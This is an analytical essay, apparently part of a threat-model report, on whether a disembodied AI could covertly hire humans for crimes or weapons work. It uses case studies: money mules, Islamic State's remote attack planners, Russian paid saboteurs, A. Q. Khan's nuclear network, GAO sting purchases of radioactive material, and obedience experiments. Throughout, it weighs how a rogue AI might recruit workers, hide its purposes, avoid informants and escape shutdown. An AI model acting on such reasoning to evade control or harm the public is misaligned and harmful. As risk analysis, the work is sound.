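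Recruiting on this scale takes a lot of advertising. Hao and colleagues cite a study by Goett, who found 177 advertisements for mules on 80 job boards in seven weeks, with recruiters often using several company names. An AI could write the advertisements, conduct the interviews and answer questions about labels very cheaply. It would still need new applicants every day, and after a year more than 1,100 unpaid former workers could warn others about the company.

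Employers caused much of this turnover themselves. The North Korean programmers paid Chapman every month, and she stayed for three years. If 100 workers each stayed that long, the employer would need only about 33 recruits a year. An AI with money and a harmless task could therefore avoid most of the recruiting by paying people on time. Wages help less when the task is criminal, because a money mule's account may be useful only until the first victim complains or the bank notices the pattern.

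## Attacks directed over the internet and the problem of informants

Most of the reshipping workers who kept asking about their wages thought they worked in logistics. It is harder to hire someone who knows that the job is to burn down a warehouse or kill a stranger, because that person risks years in prison for an employer they know only from messages. From about 2014 to 2017, the extremist group Islamic State tried to recruit sympathisers who wanted to fight for its cause. More recently, Russia, Iran and criminal gangs have offered strangers money to carry out attacks.

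### Planners in Syria and recruits abroad

Islamic State members in Syria and Iraq used encrypted messaging apps to guide attacks by people they had mostly never met. *ISIL's Virtual Planners* (Gartenstein-Ross and Blackman, 2017) describes how the group, also known as ISIL, gave each planner a region that matched his nationality and languages. The planner looked for sympathisers there, discussed targets and dates with them and talked them through their doubts. Indian intelligence officials believed that one planner was in touch with more than 800 people in India.

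Constant messages could create what Gartenstein-Ross and Blackman call "remote intimacy", which replaced some of the social pressure that group members feel when they meet in person. Timothy B. Lee doubted that an AI could win such commitment from people it never met. The planners' record is some evidence that one could, but they had advantages that an unknown AI would lack. Many of their recruits already supported Islamic State, and some made contact first. The planners also wrote from inside the group's territory. Hughes and Meleagrou-Hitchens (2017), in *The Threat to the United States from the Islamic State’s Virtual Entrepreneurs*, think this gave them credibility they might have lost elsewhere.

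A planner could change a plan quickly when a recruit hesitated. Rachid Kassim, who recruited in France, wanted a 23-year-old woman to carry out an attack in which the police would probably kill her. When she became reluctant, he put her in touch with women who were preparing an attack in Paris. Their car bomb failed, and French police arrested the group in September 2016. Gartenstein-Ross and Blackman cite the case as evidence of the planners' speed and agility. But by joining two plots, Kassim also made it possible for police to find all the women through any one of them.

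### How the plots ended

Hughes and Meleagrou-Hitchens count 38 Islamic State-inspired plots and attacks in the United States between March 2014 and March 2017. In at least eight of them, or 21 per cent, the recruits had been in digital contact with a planner. A European study they cite also counts 38 plots, from 2014 to October 2016, and finds online instruction in 19 of them. Dass (2024), in *Islamic State-Khorasan Province’s Virtual Planning*, gives the European figure as at least 16, probably because three of the 19 plots involved people who had already fought abroad.

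The eight American plots ended as follows.

| Recruits | Outcome | Informant or undercover officer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simpson and Soofi, with help from Kareem | Attacked an event in Garland, Texas; both gunmen died before getting inside | Undercover agent in contact with a gunman |
| Rahim, Wright and Rovinski | Officers shot Rahim when he tried to attack them with a knife | None reported |
| Mumuni and Saleh | Mumuni stabbed an FBI agent during a search, but body armour stopped the knife | A source tipped off the FBI |
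| Abdulkader | Arrest | Informant |
| Sullivan | Arrest | Undercover officer |
| Aziz | Arrest | None reported |
| Lutchman | Arrest | Three informants |
| Jalloh | Arrest | Informant |

Only the Garland plot reached its target, and the only people who died in the eight plots were three of the recruits. (Sullivan had murdered a neighbour some months earlier, for reasons that investigators never fully established.)

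Dass counts 57 remotely directed Islamic State plots between 2014 and 2020, of which 89 per cent failed. Most of the roughly six that succeeded used simple means such as knives or vehicles. Cragin and Weil (2018), in *“Virtual Planners” in the Arsenal of Islamic State External Operations*, also conclude that remotely planned attacks in Europe and the United States had been less successful than attacks by fighters whom the group sent home.

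One reason is that planners knew very little about the people they were directing. Emanuel Lutchman's planner told him to attack a crowd in New York State on New Year's Eve 2015. Lutchman had spent most of the previous ten years in prison, had apparently stopped taking his psychiatric medication and had no money, so an informant paid the $40 for his supplies. Planners also spent 17 months on a small group in India whose members could not follow instructions, and the planners were not there to see what the group was doing wrong. The police were listening to the group's phones and arrested its members.

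The March 2024 attack on Crocus City Hall in Moscow may be an important exception. Four men killed more than 130 people, and one of them said on video that a preacher had contacted him on the messaging app Telegram and offered him money. If that is true, paid recruits carried out a massacre for someone they knew only online. But he was speaking to Russian interrogators, so his statement is weak evidence. Dass adds that the attackers probably had links to a wider network in Dagestan, where Russian security services found weapons and explosives. Local accomplices may therefore have given much of the help that could not be given through messages.

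### Telling a willing recruit from an officer

In 2016 a planner called Abu Sa'ad al-Sudani introduced Mohamed Bailor Jalloh, a recruit in Virginia, to another of his American contacts, hoping that the two would plan an attack together. The contact was an FBI informant, so al-Sudani had himself exposed a recruit who might otherwise have stayed hidden.

He made the mistake because he could see only messages, and an undercover officer can write the same messages as a willing recruit. Both can sound angry, ask sensible questions and promise to carry out the attack. All three people Lutchman thought were his accomplices worked for the FBI.

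Eagerness is poor evidence of sincerity, because very few ordinary people will agree to a serious crime, while an officer has a professional reason to agree. If 1,000 people answer a recruiter and ten of them are officers who say yes to everything, officers could make up a large share of those who agree.

| Request | Share of the other 990 who agree | Others who agree | Officers who agree | Officers among all who agree |
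| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Put up a poster | 50% | 495 | 10 | 2% |
| Start a fire | 5% | about 50 | 10 | 17% |
| Kill someone | 0.5% | about 5 | 10 | 67% |

These figures are invented, but the pattern holds whenever officers are more willing to agree than other people. The worse the crime, the larger the share of apparent volunteers who work for the police. Each additional approach also raises the chance of meeting an officer. If one volunteer in ten were an officer, a recruiter who took on seven would probably have taken on at least one officer.

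Recruits have the same difficulty, since the person asking them to commit a crime may also be an undercover officer. This gives careful people good reason to stay away, so a remote recruiter is left with more reckless and gullible recruits.

In at least five of the eight American plots, an informant or undercover officer was in contact with the recruits. This doesn't mean that five in eight of the people a planner approached were officers. The FBI often noticed recruits first, because they praised Islamic State in public, and then sent someone to befriend them. Plots with informants are also more likely to become known, because informants produce evidence that prosecutors can use. An officer's presence doesn't guarantee that the police will stop an attack. An undercover agent had been writing to one of the Garland gunmen for some time before the shooting.

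Informants also have an advantage over a distant recruiter because they can meet the recruit. They can drive him to a shop, lend him money and notice that he is getting nervous. An AI could search its conversations for small inconsistencies more patiently than a human planner, but the police could use AI to write an officer's messages without them.

People outside the plot can also expose it. Justin Sullivan's father called the police because his son was destroying religious statues. But not everyone who turns a recruiter down goes to the authorities. Abdul Raheem Ali-Skelton refused when two planners asked him to carry out an attack, but a court later convicted him of lying about his contact with the planners.

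### Sabotage for a few hundred euros

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, European governments expelled many Russian intelligence officers. *Students recruited via Telegram, amateur saboteurs and hitmen* (Sahuquillo, 2026) describes how Russia has outsourced operations in Europe since then. *‘You Attacked the Home of a Very High-Ranking Individual in Britain’* (Richterova, 2026) treats the fires linked to the British politician Keir Starmer as part of the same campaign.

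The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a Dutch research institute, tracks these operations with the think tank GLOBSEC. ICCT's *More of the Same. Russia’s Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026) lists 151 incidents between February 2022 and February 2026 and 172 participants. About 95 per cent of the participants had no formal connection with Russian intelligence. Only 26, or 15 per cent, had clear pro-Kremlin views, and most of those also took money.

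The pay is low for the risk. *Responding to Russian Sabotage Financing*, a report by the British defence think tank RUSI, says that recruiters offered a few dollars for spraying graffiti, $400 for putting up a camera and up to $10,000 for a murder. Gloaguen (2026), in *Les opérations « hybrides » russes en Europe*, describes men who painted slogans in Paris in June 2024 for about €100 a day each. Many recruits never receive the full amount. An 18-year-old convicted in Lithuania of setting fire to an IKEA shop had expected €10,000 but got a used car.

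Handlers often start with a small task and gradually assign more serious ones for more pay. Cathy Junior's employer similarly promoted her from parcels to Apple products. Starting small lets a handler see whether someone is reliable, but it is much less useful for detecting informants, because the police can let a source put up a few posters.

The recruits are older than press reports about teenagers suggest. Of the 172 people in the ICCT count, 11 were under 18, the youngest being 16, and another 14 were between 18 and 21. *Mapping Russia’s covert low-level agent networks in Europe* (Schuurman, 2026) studied 145 people and found that they were typically in their mid-thirties. Forty-four of the people in the ICCT count had a criminal record.

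Most recruits know that what they are doing is wrong, but some do not know who they are doing it for. According to ICCT, after handlers failed to get a house burned down, they offered a reward for the arson in a white supremacist Telegram group and lied about who lived there. Readers of the offer would have known about the crime but not its purpose. Such recruits are useful to an employer because they can commit the crime but have very little to tell the police about the client.

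### Completed jobs and bad work

ICCT and GLOBSEC's first report covered 110 incidents up to July 2025. Vlasenko (2025), in *Russia maintains network for hybrid warfare in Europe*, reports that the perpetrators carried out 89 of them, or 81 per cent, and that the authorities foiled the other 21. The 81 per cent rate is far above the 11 per cent success rate of Islamic State's remote plots, but the two rates measure different things, because many of the Russian tasks were easy, such as pouring paint over a monument, and nobody expected the recruits to die. The true number of foiled plots is also probably much higher, because intelligence services do not always announce them.

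Recruits who carry out a job may still do it badly. In September 2024 a network working for Russian military intelligence tried twice to burn equipment at a Lithuanian company that supplies Ukraine. The second pair of recruits travelled from Spain and failed to set the equipment on fire. The network also used an intermediary in Spain and sent a Cuban to inspect the damage, so two attempts at one target took at least six people. Novinite's *Wagner Operatives Recruited to Carry Out Sabotage Across Europe* reports that Russian intelligence also finds saboteurs through members of the mercenary group Wagner. These intermediaries make the campaign easy to expand, but they also make it less competent and less secret.

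Handlers keep people who work well. More than a third of the agents in Schuurman's data took part in several operations, and over a quarter worked in several countries. The common description of these agents as disposable is therefore only partly right. It fits the IKEA arsonist better than it fits agents who were used repeatedly.

### Iran, and violence for sale

Iran has used a similar method in Israel. Since 2024 Israeli prosecutors have charged dozens of citizens with doing paid tasks for handlers they met online. The work often began with graffiti or photographs, and some handlers later offered money for a killing. ICCT suggests that Russia may have left some of its Scandinavian operations to Iran, which has connections to a criminal network in Sweden. This is a hypothesis to explain why Russia seems to do so little there.

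Criminals also sell violence to one another, which police call violence as a service. *Europol Tackles Violence-as-a-Service* (Riehle, 2025) describes how recruiters find young people online and pay them for threats, assaults or killings, so that those who order the violence stay out of reach. Europol set up a task force against this in April 2025. Europol's *Operational Taskforce GRIMM* reports 193 arrests in the first six months, and Associated Press' *Europol task force nets 280 arrests as 'violence for hire' spreads* (2026) reports 280 in the first year. Arrests therefore slowed to 87 in the second six months.

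Euronews (2026) reports that the task force identified more than 1,400 people with links to the trade over the same year. If everyone arrested was among them, the police arrested about one in five. That share is within the range for money mules, even though murder is far more serious than passing on money. The comparison is rough, since some of the 1,400 may live beyond the reach of European police or have only a loose connection to any crime.

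### Can a recruiter afford to lose recruits?

Russian recruiters hardly try to keep informants out. Researchers and investigators at a RUSI workshop had contacted some of them undercover on Telegram. The recruiters asked only for a copy of a passport or a few personal details, checked none of it and offered a list of tasks to choose from. Journalists from the investigative network OCCRP also posed as a recruit and chatted with an account called Privet Bot. OCCRP's *'Make a Molotov Cocktail'* quotes a source at a German security agency who calls low-level agents "cheap, fast and safe".

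Directing an attack over the internet is safe for the recruiter because he is in another country. If the recruit turns out to be an undercover officer, the recruiter can close the account and write to someone else. Gartenstein-Ross and Blackman wrote in January 2017 that remote planning did not put Islamic State's key people at risk of capture.

The planners were easier to reach than that suggests. Junaid Hussain, a British former hacker, had contact with recruits in six of the eight American plots, and al-Sudani had contact with recruits in the other two. Airstrikes had killed both men by mid-2016. Dass reports that the number of remotely directed plots fell sharply after 2016, which he attributes partly to the deaths of planners and partly to Islamic State's loss of territory. Russia's recruiters do not face airstrikes, and nobody can kill an AI that way, though the authorities could close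 its accounts or shut down the computers it runs on.

Losing a recruit also does more damage than having to find a new one, because an arrested saboteur has a phone full of messages and a record of payments. One specialist at the RUSI workshop had traced payments of about $1,000 each from a single broker's cryptocurrency wallet to three saboteurs in Europe, so identifying one could help the police find the other two. Schuurman's full article, *Russia's low-level agents*, finds that careless security by Russian officers has limited the government's ability to deny involvement.

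Whether a recruiter can accept these losses depends on what he wants. Russia can gain even from a failed operation. RUSI points out that a man caught with petrol outside a depot still frightens people and takes up police time. Islamic State could also use a failed attack as propaganda. Neither needed the recruit afterwards or was trying to hide that it existed.

An AI that wanted to spread fear could accept the same losses, but one that needed people to build or run something in secret could not, because it would need the same trained people for months. The first informant would tell the police that someone was recruiting for a serious crime, and investigators who followed the messages and payments might discover that an AI was behind them. The authorities could then shut the AI down, whereas Russia faces expelled diplomats and more sanctions when its operations are exposed.

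### Plots that nobody has found

German authorities recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025, while ICCT attributes only 15 incidents in Germany to Russia since 2022. Some of the 320 were probably ordinary vandalism or the work of other groups, but the authorities rarely identify the perpetrators. If Russia was behind even a tenth of the 320, it carried out about twice as many operations in Germany that year as ICCT has counted since 2022.

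Cases also come to light slowly. Of the 41 incidents that ICCT added in February 2026, 29 had happened before the second half of 2025 but were missing from its first report. Success rates for recent operations and estimates of how many recruits the police catch are therefore provisional.

Studies of arrested recruits mostly cover those who were careless or unlucky. The Moscow Times' *Dismissing Russian Agents as ‘Disposable’ Misses How Espionage Works* (2026) argues that the focus on disposable agents diverts attention from unidentified recruits who are moving on to more complex tasks. This argument is hard to test because such people do not appear in any data, but Schuurman's finding about repeated use makes it more plausible.

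The Islamic State figures may miss both failures and successes. Dass's 57 plots probably exclude a sympathiser who chatted with a planner for a week and then lost interest, and a successful attack whose planner left no trace. On the day of the Garland attack, one of the gunmen exchanged 109 encrypted messages with someone overseas, probably Hussain. The FBI knew how many messages there were but could not read them.

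## Secret purchasing networks for nuclear and missile programmes

Governments that secretly want nuclear weapons or missiles have relied for decades on people who may not know they are helping, because many of the parts for these weapons look like parts for something else. A machinist who cuts aluminium tubes to a drawing may have no idea that anything is wrong, whereas a man paid to burn down a warehouse knows he is committing a crime, even if he does not know who wants it done. The governments buy through front companies, which hide the real buyer, and often name a false end user, a harmless-sounding customer who will never use the goods.

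### A. Q. Khan's network

The best-known network of this kind belonged to A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani nuclear scientist. From the 1970s he discreetly bought equipment abroad for Pakistan's gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at high speed to concentrate the type of uranium used in reactor fuel and, at higher concentrations, in bombs. RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux?* (2023) describes how Khan later used the network to sell the same technology for profit. Iran received drawings and sample machines in the late 1980s, and North Korea received about two dozen centrifuges around 2000. Libya ordered a complete plant with 10,000 centrifuges, for which Khan would have needed about a million parts.

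Khan made his first offer to Libya in January 1984, and his network collapsed in late 2003 and early 2004, so he was selling or trying to sell for about 20 years. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites worldwide, investigated after Libya gave up its programme. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008) lists suppliers in 13 countries, including Liechtenstein and South Korea. Albright and Rietz, in *Closing the Tinners' Swiss Criminal Case*, put the number of key people in the network at more than 50.

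Khan's main organiser was B. S. A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai who had met him while selling air conditioners to his laboratory. According to findings published by Malaysia's Inspector General of Police (2004), Tahir told the police that he had shipped two containers of used centrifuges to Iran in the mid-1990s, and that the buyer had paid about $3 million in cash, in two briefcases.

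### Thirty people in a Malaysian workshop

In 2001 Tahir brought an order to SCOPE, a precision engineering firm near Kuala Lumpur with about 30 permanent staff. He told the firm the parts were for the oil and gas industry, and the staff believed the customer was in Dubai. He also sent a Swiss consultant, Urs Tinner, who chose and installed machines and supervised the work from April 2002. Tinner took back each drawing once the workshop had finished the part, saying he was protecting trade secrets, and nobody became suspicious. The order was worth 13 million ringgit, then about $3.4 million. SCOPE sent the parts to Dubai in four shipments between December 2002 and August 2003.

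Timothy B. Lee expected helpers to want an explanation, and SCOPE's staff had a false one that fitted everything they could see. The police later showed photographs of the parts to Malaysian nuclear specialists, who could not say for certain that the parts belonged to a centrifuge. The specialists said the parts could fit many industrial or household devices, so they would need to see much more of the assembled machine to be sure.

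The police account is a little too favourable to SCOPE. The police argue at length that the firm broke no law and that foreign reports had exaggerated its role, but Albright and Rietz include SCOPE's directors and employees among the people involved with the network who were never prosecuted. The managers may have known more than they admitted. But if specialists could not identify the parts, machinists probably could not either.

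In 1986, Libya got work from an even more skilled group through a different middleman. Engineers at a foreign company drew up detailed designs for four nuclear facilities, including a pilot plant for extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel. When the IAEA traced some of the engineers years later, they said they had known that the work was secret and that the buildings had to suit a hot, dry climate, but not who the client was. They must have understood that they were designing nuclear plants, so this case is weaker evidence than the workshop that a purpose can be hidden from workers. But it shows that professionals will do months of demanding work for a client whose name they never learn. The designs that reached Libya lacked their core and most sensitive parts, and Libya built none of the four facilities.

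### The middlemen who knew

Ordering the right parts required someone who knew what they were for. The Malaysian police believed that some suppliers knew, mostly Europeans who had dealt with Khan since the 1980s. Urs Tinner's father Friedrich, an engineer, had supplied Khan since the 1970s and brought both his sons into the business. All three later admitted knowingly helping Libya's nuclear weapons programme.

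These helpers were expensive. Swiss judges heard evidence that Tahir had paid the Tinners 22.5 million francs, roughly four times the value of SCOPE's whole order, although part of that was for goods they supplied. Christina Chapman's help with laptops was far cheaper, but she only had to follow instructions, while the Tinners had to tell a factory what to make and judge whether the work was done properly.

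The Tinners also changed sides, and in June 2003 they signed a $1 million contract with the CIA, which used a front company of its own. Press reports say Urs had been helping the CIA since 2000 or 2001, but his father's evidence in court suggested that the collaboration began in 2003. Despite repeated questions in court, the Tinners would not explain in detail or prove how much their work had helped to break up the network. The judges thought the family had cooperated mainly because they feared the consequences of refusing and wanted money at a time when Tahir was not paying them reliably.

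Taking back the drawings kept SCOPE's machinists from learning too much, but it gave no protection against the man who collected them. Compartmentation protects a project from workers who see only a small part of it. The damaging informants in this case were near the centre and knew enough to have information worth selling.

### The seizure of the BBC China

On 4 October 2003 the BBC China, a German-owned cargo ship sailing from Dubai to Libya, made an unscheduled stop at Taranto in southern Italy. American and Italian officials gave the captain five container numbers and took those containers away. The Malaysian police list the contents as more than 25,000 parts of nine kinds, in wooden boxes with SCOPE's logo. The parts included 2,208 casings, enough for about a fifth of the planned plant if each centrifuge needed one.

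Western intelligence services had been following Khan for some time and already had informants in the network. According to RUSI, the seizure gave them physical evidence they could show Libya without revealing all their sources. Urs Tinner claimed on Swiss television that he had tipped off the Americans about the delivery, but Swissinfo reports that prosecutors could not establish whether this was true. Libya renounced its weapons programme in December, and Khan confessed on Pakistani television early the next year.

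Ordinary trade controls had done much less to expose the workshop. SCOPE's aluminium needed no special permission, and Malaysian law did not cover the finished parts. SCOPE's paperwork showed the parts going only as far as Dubai, so a customs officer who saw it would have had little reason to open a box.

Controls had some effect in earlier cases elsewhere. Libya bought centrifuge drawings and components from Khan in 1991, but a United Nations embargo the next year prevented it from completing the deal, and much of the equipment stayed in storage in Dubai. Jordan impounded goods that Friedrich Tinner had sent to Iraq in 1990. Such measures delayed the buyers by years, which gave informants more time to talk.

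Even after the seizure, not everything stopped. Tahir said that a cargo of electrical equipment reached Libya through Dubai about two weeks later.

### How far Libya was from a working plant

Libya had money, government backing and a supplier with a proven design, so the IAEA's account of what the country achieved is useful evidence about what a buyer needs besides parts.

| Date | Progress |
| --- | --- |
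| 1984 | Libya turns down Khan's offer as too demanding for its industry and scientists |
| 1997 | It receives 20 assembled centrifuges of an older type and components for 200 more |
| October 2000 | By this date its technicians have run a single centrifuge successfully |
| Late 2000 to April 2002 | They start installing groups of 9, 19 and 64 machines, but finish none before moving the equipment for security reasons |
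| From December 2002 | Components for a newer type arrive in large quantities, without any rotating parts |
| December 2003 | Libya abandons the programme |

The three unfinished groups would have held 92 centrifuges, less than 1 per cent of the 10,000 on order. Libya told the IAEA that it had enriched no uranium. It had also received nuclear weapon design documents, but the agency concluded that Libya could not design or make the components.

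The missing rotating parts alone would have stopped the new plant, because centrifuges work by spinning and SCOPE did not have the skill to make the parts that spin. According to RUSI, some of Khan's other goods were so poor that he had to replace them. Tahir said that one of Khan's middlemen also failed to get pipes for a workshop in Libya after Libya had paid for them.

But the older machines came fully assembled, and Libya still didn't test one successfully until about three years after delivery. Much of the difficulty was probably a lack of tacit skill, which people learn by practice and cannot fully write down. For example, an experienced mechanic can hear a loose part in an engine, but a beginner could not learn to hear it from a manual. Khan's network tried to supply some of this skill. Tahir said that a middleman had twice sent seven or eight Libyan technicians to Spain to learn to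 use a single machine tool.

An AI could give technicians more help than a box of drawings, by answering their questions in Arabic at any hour and looking at photographs of each step. Libya's earlier experience suggests that this might not be enough. A foreign centrifuge expert worked in person with its technicians from the early 1980s until 1992, and by Libya's own account they never produced a working machine.

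Iran bought from the same supplier and did far better. It has since developed at least ten models of centrifuge and enriched thousands of kilograms of uranium. Researchers still disagree about how much of this it owed to Khan. Iran also had longer to work on the problem, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of skill. Still, the difference in results makes it unlikely that the deliveries mattered most.

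An AI could look for engineers who already had the right experience, whereas Libya's government was largely limited to one country's technicians. The work is easiest to hide while the parts are separate, but a million parts have to be assembled into a plant before they are of any use. Experienced engineers would be much more likely than SCOPE's machinists to recognise what they were building, especially at that final stage.

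The price would also be high. The CIA believed Khan had charged Libya $100 million, but the Libyans said they thought it was $200 million. SCOPE's order comes to only 2 or 3 per cent of either figure. Work by people who did not know its purpose was a small part of the cost, so an AI that could recruit such people cheaply would still have had to pay for most of the project.

### Iranian buyers in 2025 and 2026

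No network quite like Khan's has appeared since, but Iran still buys foreign parts through intermediaries. On 13 July 2026 a Boston jury convicted Mahdi Mohammad Sadeghi, who worked for a Massachusetts microelectronics manufacturer, according to Willkie's *Federal jury convicts Massachusetts businessman of violating sanctions against Iran* (2026). The Justice Department says that for years he and others sent sensitive parts to Iran through a company in Europe, even though he had been trained in sanctions and export law. His co-defendant in Tehran remains a fugitive. As in the Khan case, the scheme depended on someone who understood the goods and the rules and was willing to break the rules.

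A case from June 2026 shows that a seller who suspects a buyer can do little once the goods have left. Prosecutors accuse Ghomi, the head of an Iranian technology company, of supplying American equipment to customers that included Iran's nuclear and military bodies. The Washington Times (2026) reports that he allegedly used front companies in the United Arab Emirates and personally rejected warnings, on invoices and software licences, that exports to Iran were illegal. His company had annual sales of more than $10 million. No court has yet ruled on the accusations.

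Suppliers sometimes know more about what their parts are for than SCOPE's machinists did. In an April 2025 case about parts for Iranian drones, the Justice Department alleges that one defendant told Chinese suppliers by email what the parts were for and where they were going. The front companies in that case served mainly to hide the payments. The defendants allegedly used at least three of them, all in the Emirates, to pay a Chinese company for motors. The money passed through banks in the United States, which brought it within reach of American investigators. The Treasury sanctioned six organisations and two people on the day the case was announced.

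These arrangements can last a long time. In another Justice Department case, front companies in China allegedly supplied Iran from May 2007 until at least July 2020. That is longer than any of the laptop farms lasted, perhaps because each sale looks like ordinary trade and the buyer can replace a front company without moving anything physical.

The American government also tries to buy the kind of information the Tinners sold. In July 2026 it widened a reward offer for information on a company that aids Iran's missile programme to cover two of the company's employees, according to The National's *US widens reward offer for information on company aiding Iran's missile programme* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Iran's hidden web of military agencies* reports that a network of Iranian military agencies is still getting hardware past an American blockade.

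### Invented companies and radioactive material

Prosecutions reveal only the buyers who got caught. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has instead posed as a dishonest buyer. Its investigators invented companies and tried to buy radioactive material of a kind that hospitals and builders use, but that terrorists could spread with ordinary explosives in a "dirty bomb". Buyers need a licence for this material from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) or from a state the NRC has authorised to issue one.

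| GAO report | Attempt | Outcome | What the regulator did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2007 | Two licence applications from companies that existed only on paper | One licence, then offers from two suppliers; GAO withdrew the other application when the state planned a visit | Suspended licensing, then promised to visit or meet every new applicant |
| 2016 | Three applications, each with a rented but empty office | Two failures after site visits; one licence, then commitments to sell | Wrote to 37 states and trained licensing staff |
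| 2022 | Purchases with forged licences | Two American sellers shipped the material; a foreign seller's check stopped a third purchase | Reminded licence holders of the rules and began work on a new one |

The first test came close to what an AI without a body could do. Kutz, Aloise and Cooney (2007), in *Nuclear Security*, told the Senate that the NRC had issued the licence about four weeks after the application. One of the suppliers offered a discount for a larger order. The investigators had left their Washington office only for some training in radiation safety and to collect and send post. An AI could pay somebody to handle the post.

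Visits worked much better than paperwork. Across the first two tests, officials made or announced a visit for four of the five applications, and three of those four failed. GAO's *Nuclear Security* explains that the investigators had not tried to make their empty offices look like businesses. The one successful applicant in that test met an official who accepted its assurances without looking closely. An AI that hired someone to receive an inspector would depend on that person to answer questions about a business they might know nothing about.

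In 2022 the investigators avoided visits by not applying for licences. The NRC's *Response to the 2022 GAO Audit and Investigation* says that they set up five companies in four states, with websites but no premises, and copied licences from images online. When the material arrived, they refused delivery so that it went straight back to the sellers. The foreign seller sent its copy of the licence to a state regulator, which recognised the forgery and called the FBI. GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022) points out that American rules did not require this seller to check the licence, and that checking was against its financial interest.

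The NRC and GAO disagree about how dangerous these purchases are. After the first test, the NRC (2007) likened the radiation from the bomb GAO had described to that from a hospital scan of the chest and stomach. GAO also counts economic damage. It cites a 2019 accident at the University of Washington that involved less material than its investigators bought in the third test and cost $156 million in cleanup and other expenses.

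Perhaps partly for this reason, the gap is still open. In December 2022, NRC staff proposed a rule that would have made sellers verify more licences with the authorities. The commissioners were "unable to reach a decision", according to the Federal Register (2024), and the NRC dropped the proposal in April 2024. GAO had seen no further action by March 2026, and the NRC did not expect to finish adding security features to its licences until early 2027.

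In May 2026 the NRC proposed easing its requirements for portable gauges, which are common on building sites. Companies could use them after registering, paying a fee and certifying that they understand the rules. The NRC says that standard conditions would keep the material safe and secure (NRC, 2026). The 2007 investigators had asked for machines of the kind builders use, and they would probably have found registration even easier.

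## When workers notice, refuse or report

The machinists at SCOPE cut centrifuge parts for months, and none of them raised an alarm. To stop the order, one of them would have had to see that the work was wrong, refuse to do it and tell somebody who could intervene. People who say that "the workers would notice" usually mean all of these steps, which it helps to consider separately.

Suppose an AI pays a student to photograph the loading bay of a warehouse every evening for a month. She may notice that her employer is software and think nothing of it, or guess that the photographs are probably for burglars and keep taking them because her rent is due. If she refuses but tells nobody, the AI only has to find another student. Reporting the job can end the whole plan if somebody acts on the report, such as a police officer who warns the warehouse.

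### When the boss is a program

Learning that a client is software protects people only if it is a sign of something wrong, and that sign weakens as more honest clients use software. Suppose that half of all dishonest clients are programs. Discovering that a client is a program then multiplies the odds that it is dishonest by 50 if one honest client in 100 is a program, but by only 1.5 if a third are. These figures are invented, but the second case resembles RentAHuman, where about a third of the early bounties came through programmatic channels. Workers join that site expecting software to hire them. Mehta and Deshkumar found that nearly every bounty was labelled "human", so workers also have little means of telling whether a client is software.

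Messages from an AI that had no owner, or had escaped from one, would look the same as those from an agent that a shopkeeper had set up that morning. It would matter if a worker could tell the two apart.

### Do people obey a machine that asks for something wrong?

People might still follow an AI's orders less readily than a person's. Management researchers tested this in four online experiments with about 1,700 participants. In one, each participant played a personnel officer who had to cut the pay of a single parent with a two-year-old. Participants chose a figure between $0 and $5,000, and a supervisor then told them to change it to $4,151, saying that single parents miss more work. Participants with a human specialist as supervisor moved an average of 31 per cent of the way towards the supervisor's figure, while those with an AI program moved 24 per cent. In a later version, where participants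 believed they were setting a real person's bonus, the averages were 40 per cent for the human supervisor and 29 per cent for the AI.

The AI supervisor therefore had roughly three-quarters of the human supervisor's influence. In another of the experiments, a human supervisor whom the researchers described as poor at empathy and planning had no more influence than the AI, so participants may have been reacting to a cold boss more than to a machine. Participants also knew whether their supervisor was a human or an AI, so an AI that passed as a human manager would probably not lose this influence.

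The penalty may also disappear when the wrongdoing pays the person who does it. In a common test of honesty, people roll a die in private and earn more for reporting a higher number. Honest reports average 3.5. *The corruptive force of AI-generated advice* (2021) found that people who got no advice reported 4.22 on average, while those who read encouragement to lie written by GPT-2, an early language model, reported 4.99. Dishonesty rose even when participants knew software had written the text. *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (2023) found a rise from 3.98 to 4.59, while AI advice to be honest had no effect. A hired worker resembles the die-roller more than the personnel officer, because the worker gets paid.

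Two Polish experiments put a robot in charge. One, reported in *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm* (Grzyb, Maj and Doliński, 2023), adapted Stanley Milgram's experiments of the 1960s, in which a scientist told volunteers to give a stranger what they believed were electric shocks. A robot gave the orders to 20 people and a professor gave them to another 20. Science in Poland's *People will do harm when a robot tells them to* reports that 18 people in each group pressed all ten buttons. This shows that people will obey a robot, but the groups were too small to show that they obey it as readily as a professor. With 20 people, a result of 90 per cent is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 68 to 99 per cent.

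In the other experiment, people did the dull, harmless job of changing the extensions of computer files. According to SWPS University, where the researchers work, obedience was 75 per cent under a human and 63 per cent under a robot. People changed an average of 355 files for the human and 224 for the robot. The robot's weaker authority seems to have reduced people's effort more than it increased outright refusal.

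Both robots were in the room, which is impossible for an AI without a body. Milgram tried a version in which the scientist left and gave his orders by telephone. The share of volunteers who obeyed to the end fell from about two-thirds to about a fifth, and some gave weaker shocks than they said. Distance would handicap a human employer just as much, but an AI without a body always has to give orders remotely.

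### Jobs that workers think are wrong

Experiments with real jobs are better evidence about hired labour than role-play is. In *Disinformation for Hire*, Cohn, Stoop and Rahman (2022) opened an ordinary employer's account on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online tasks. In February 2021 they hired 1,200 American workers to plot Covid infections on a graph for $1.20 each. Five days later they offered everyone a second graphing job, about Covid deaths, and randomly assigned the workers to three versions. In every version they told workers that the graph would go on social media, but they never posted any.

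| Second job | Pay | Workers who completed it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plot the deaths accurately | $1.20 | 70% |
| Plot the deaths accurately | $0.60 | 51% |
| Falsify the deaths so that the curve looks flatter | $1.20 | 61% |

Thirty per cent of workers did not do even the honest job at full pay, presumably because they were busy or missed the email. Allowing for this, about 87 per cent (61 ÷ 70) of the available workers were willing to falsify the figures and 13 per cent refused on ethical grounds. Cohn and colleagues estimate that asking for a lie reduced the supply of labour about as much as a 25 per cent pay cut. The workers who falsified the figures removed 52 per cent of the deaths on average.

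The workers almost certainly noticed what they were doing, because it was written in the instructions. In a separate survey of similar workers, 44.8 per cent called the job morally unacceptable. If the two groups held the same views, about seven in ten of the workers who thought the job was wrong would have done it anyway.

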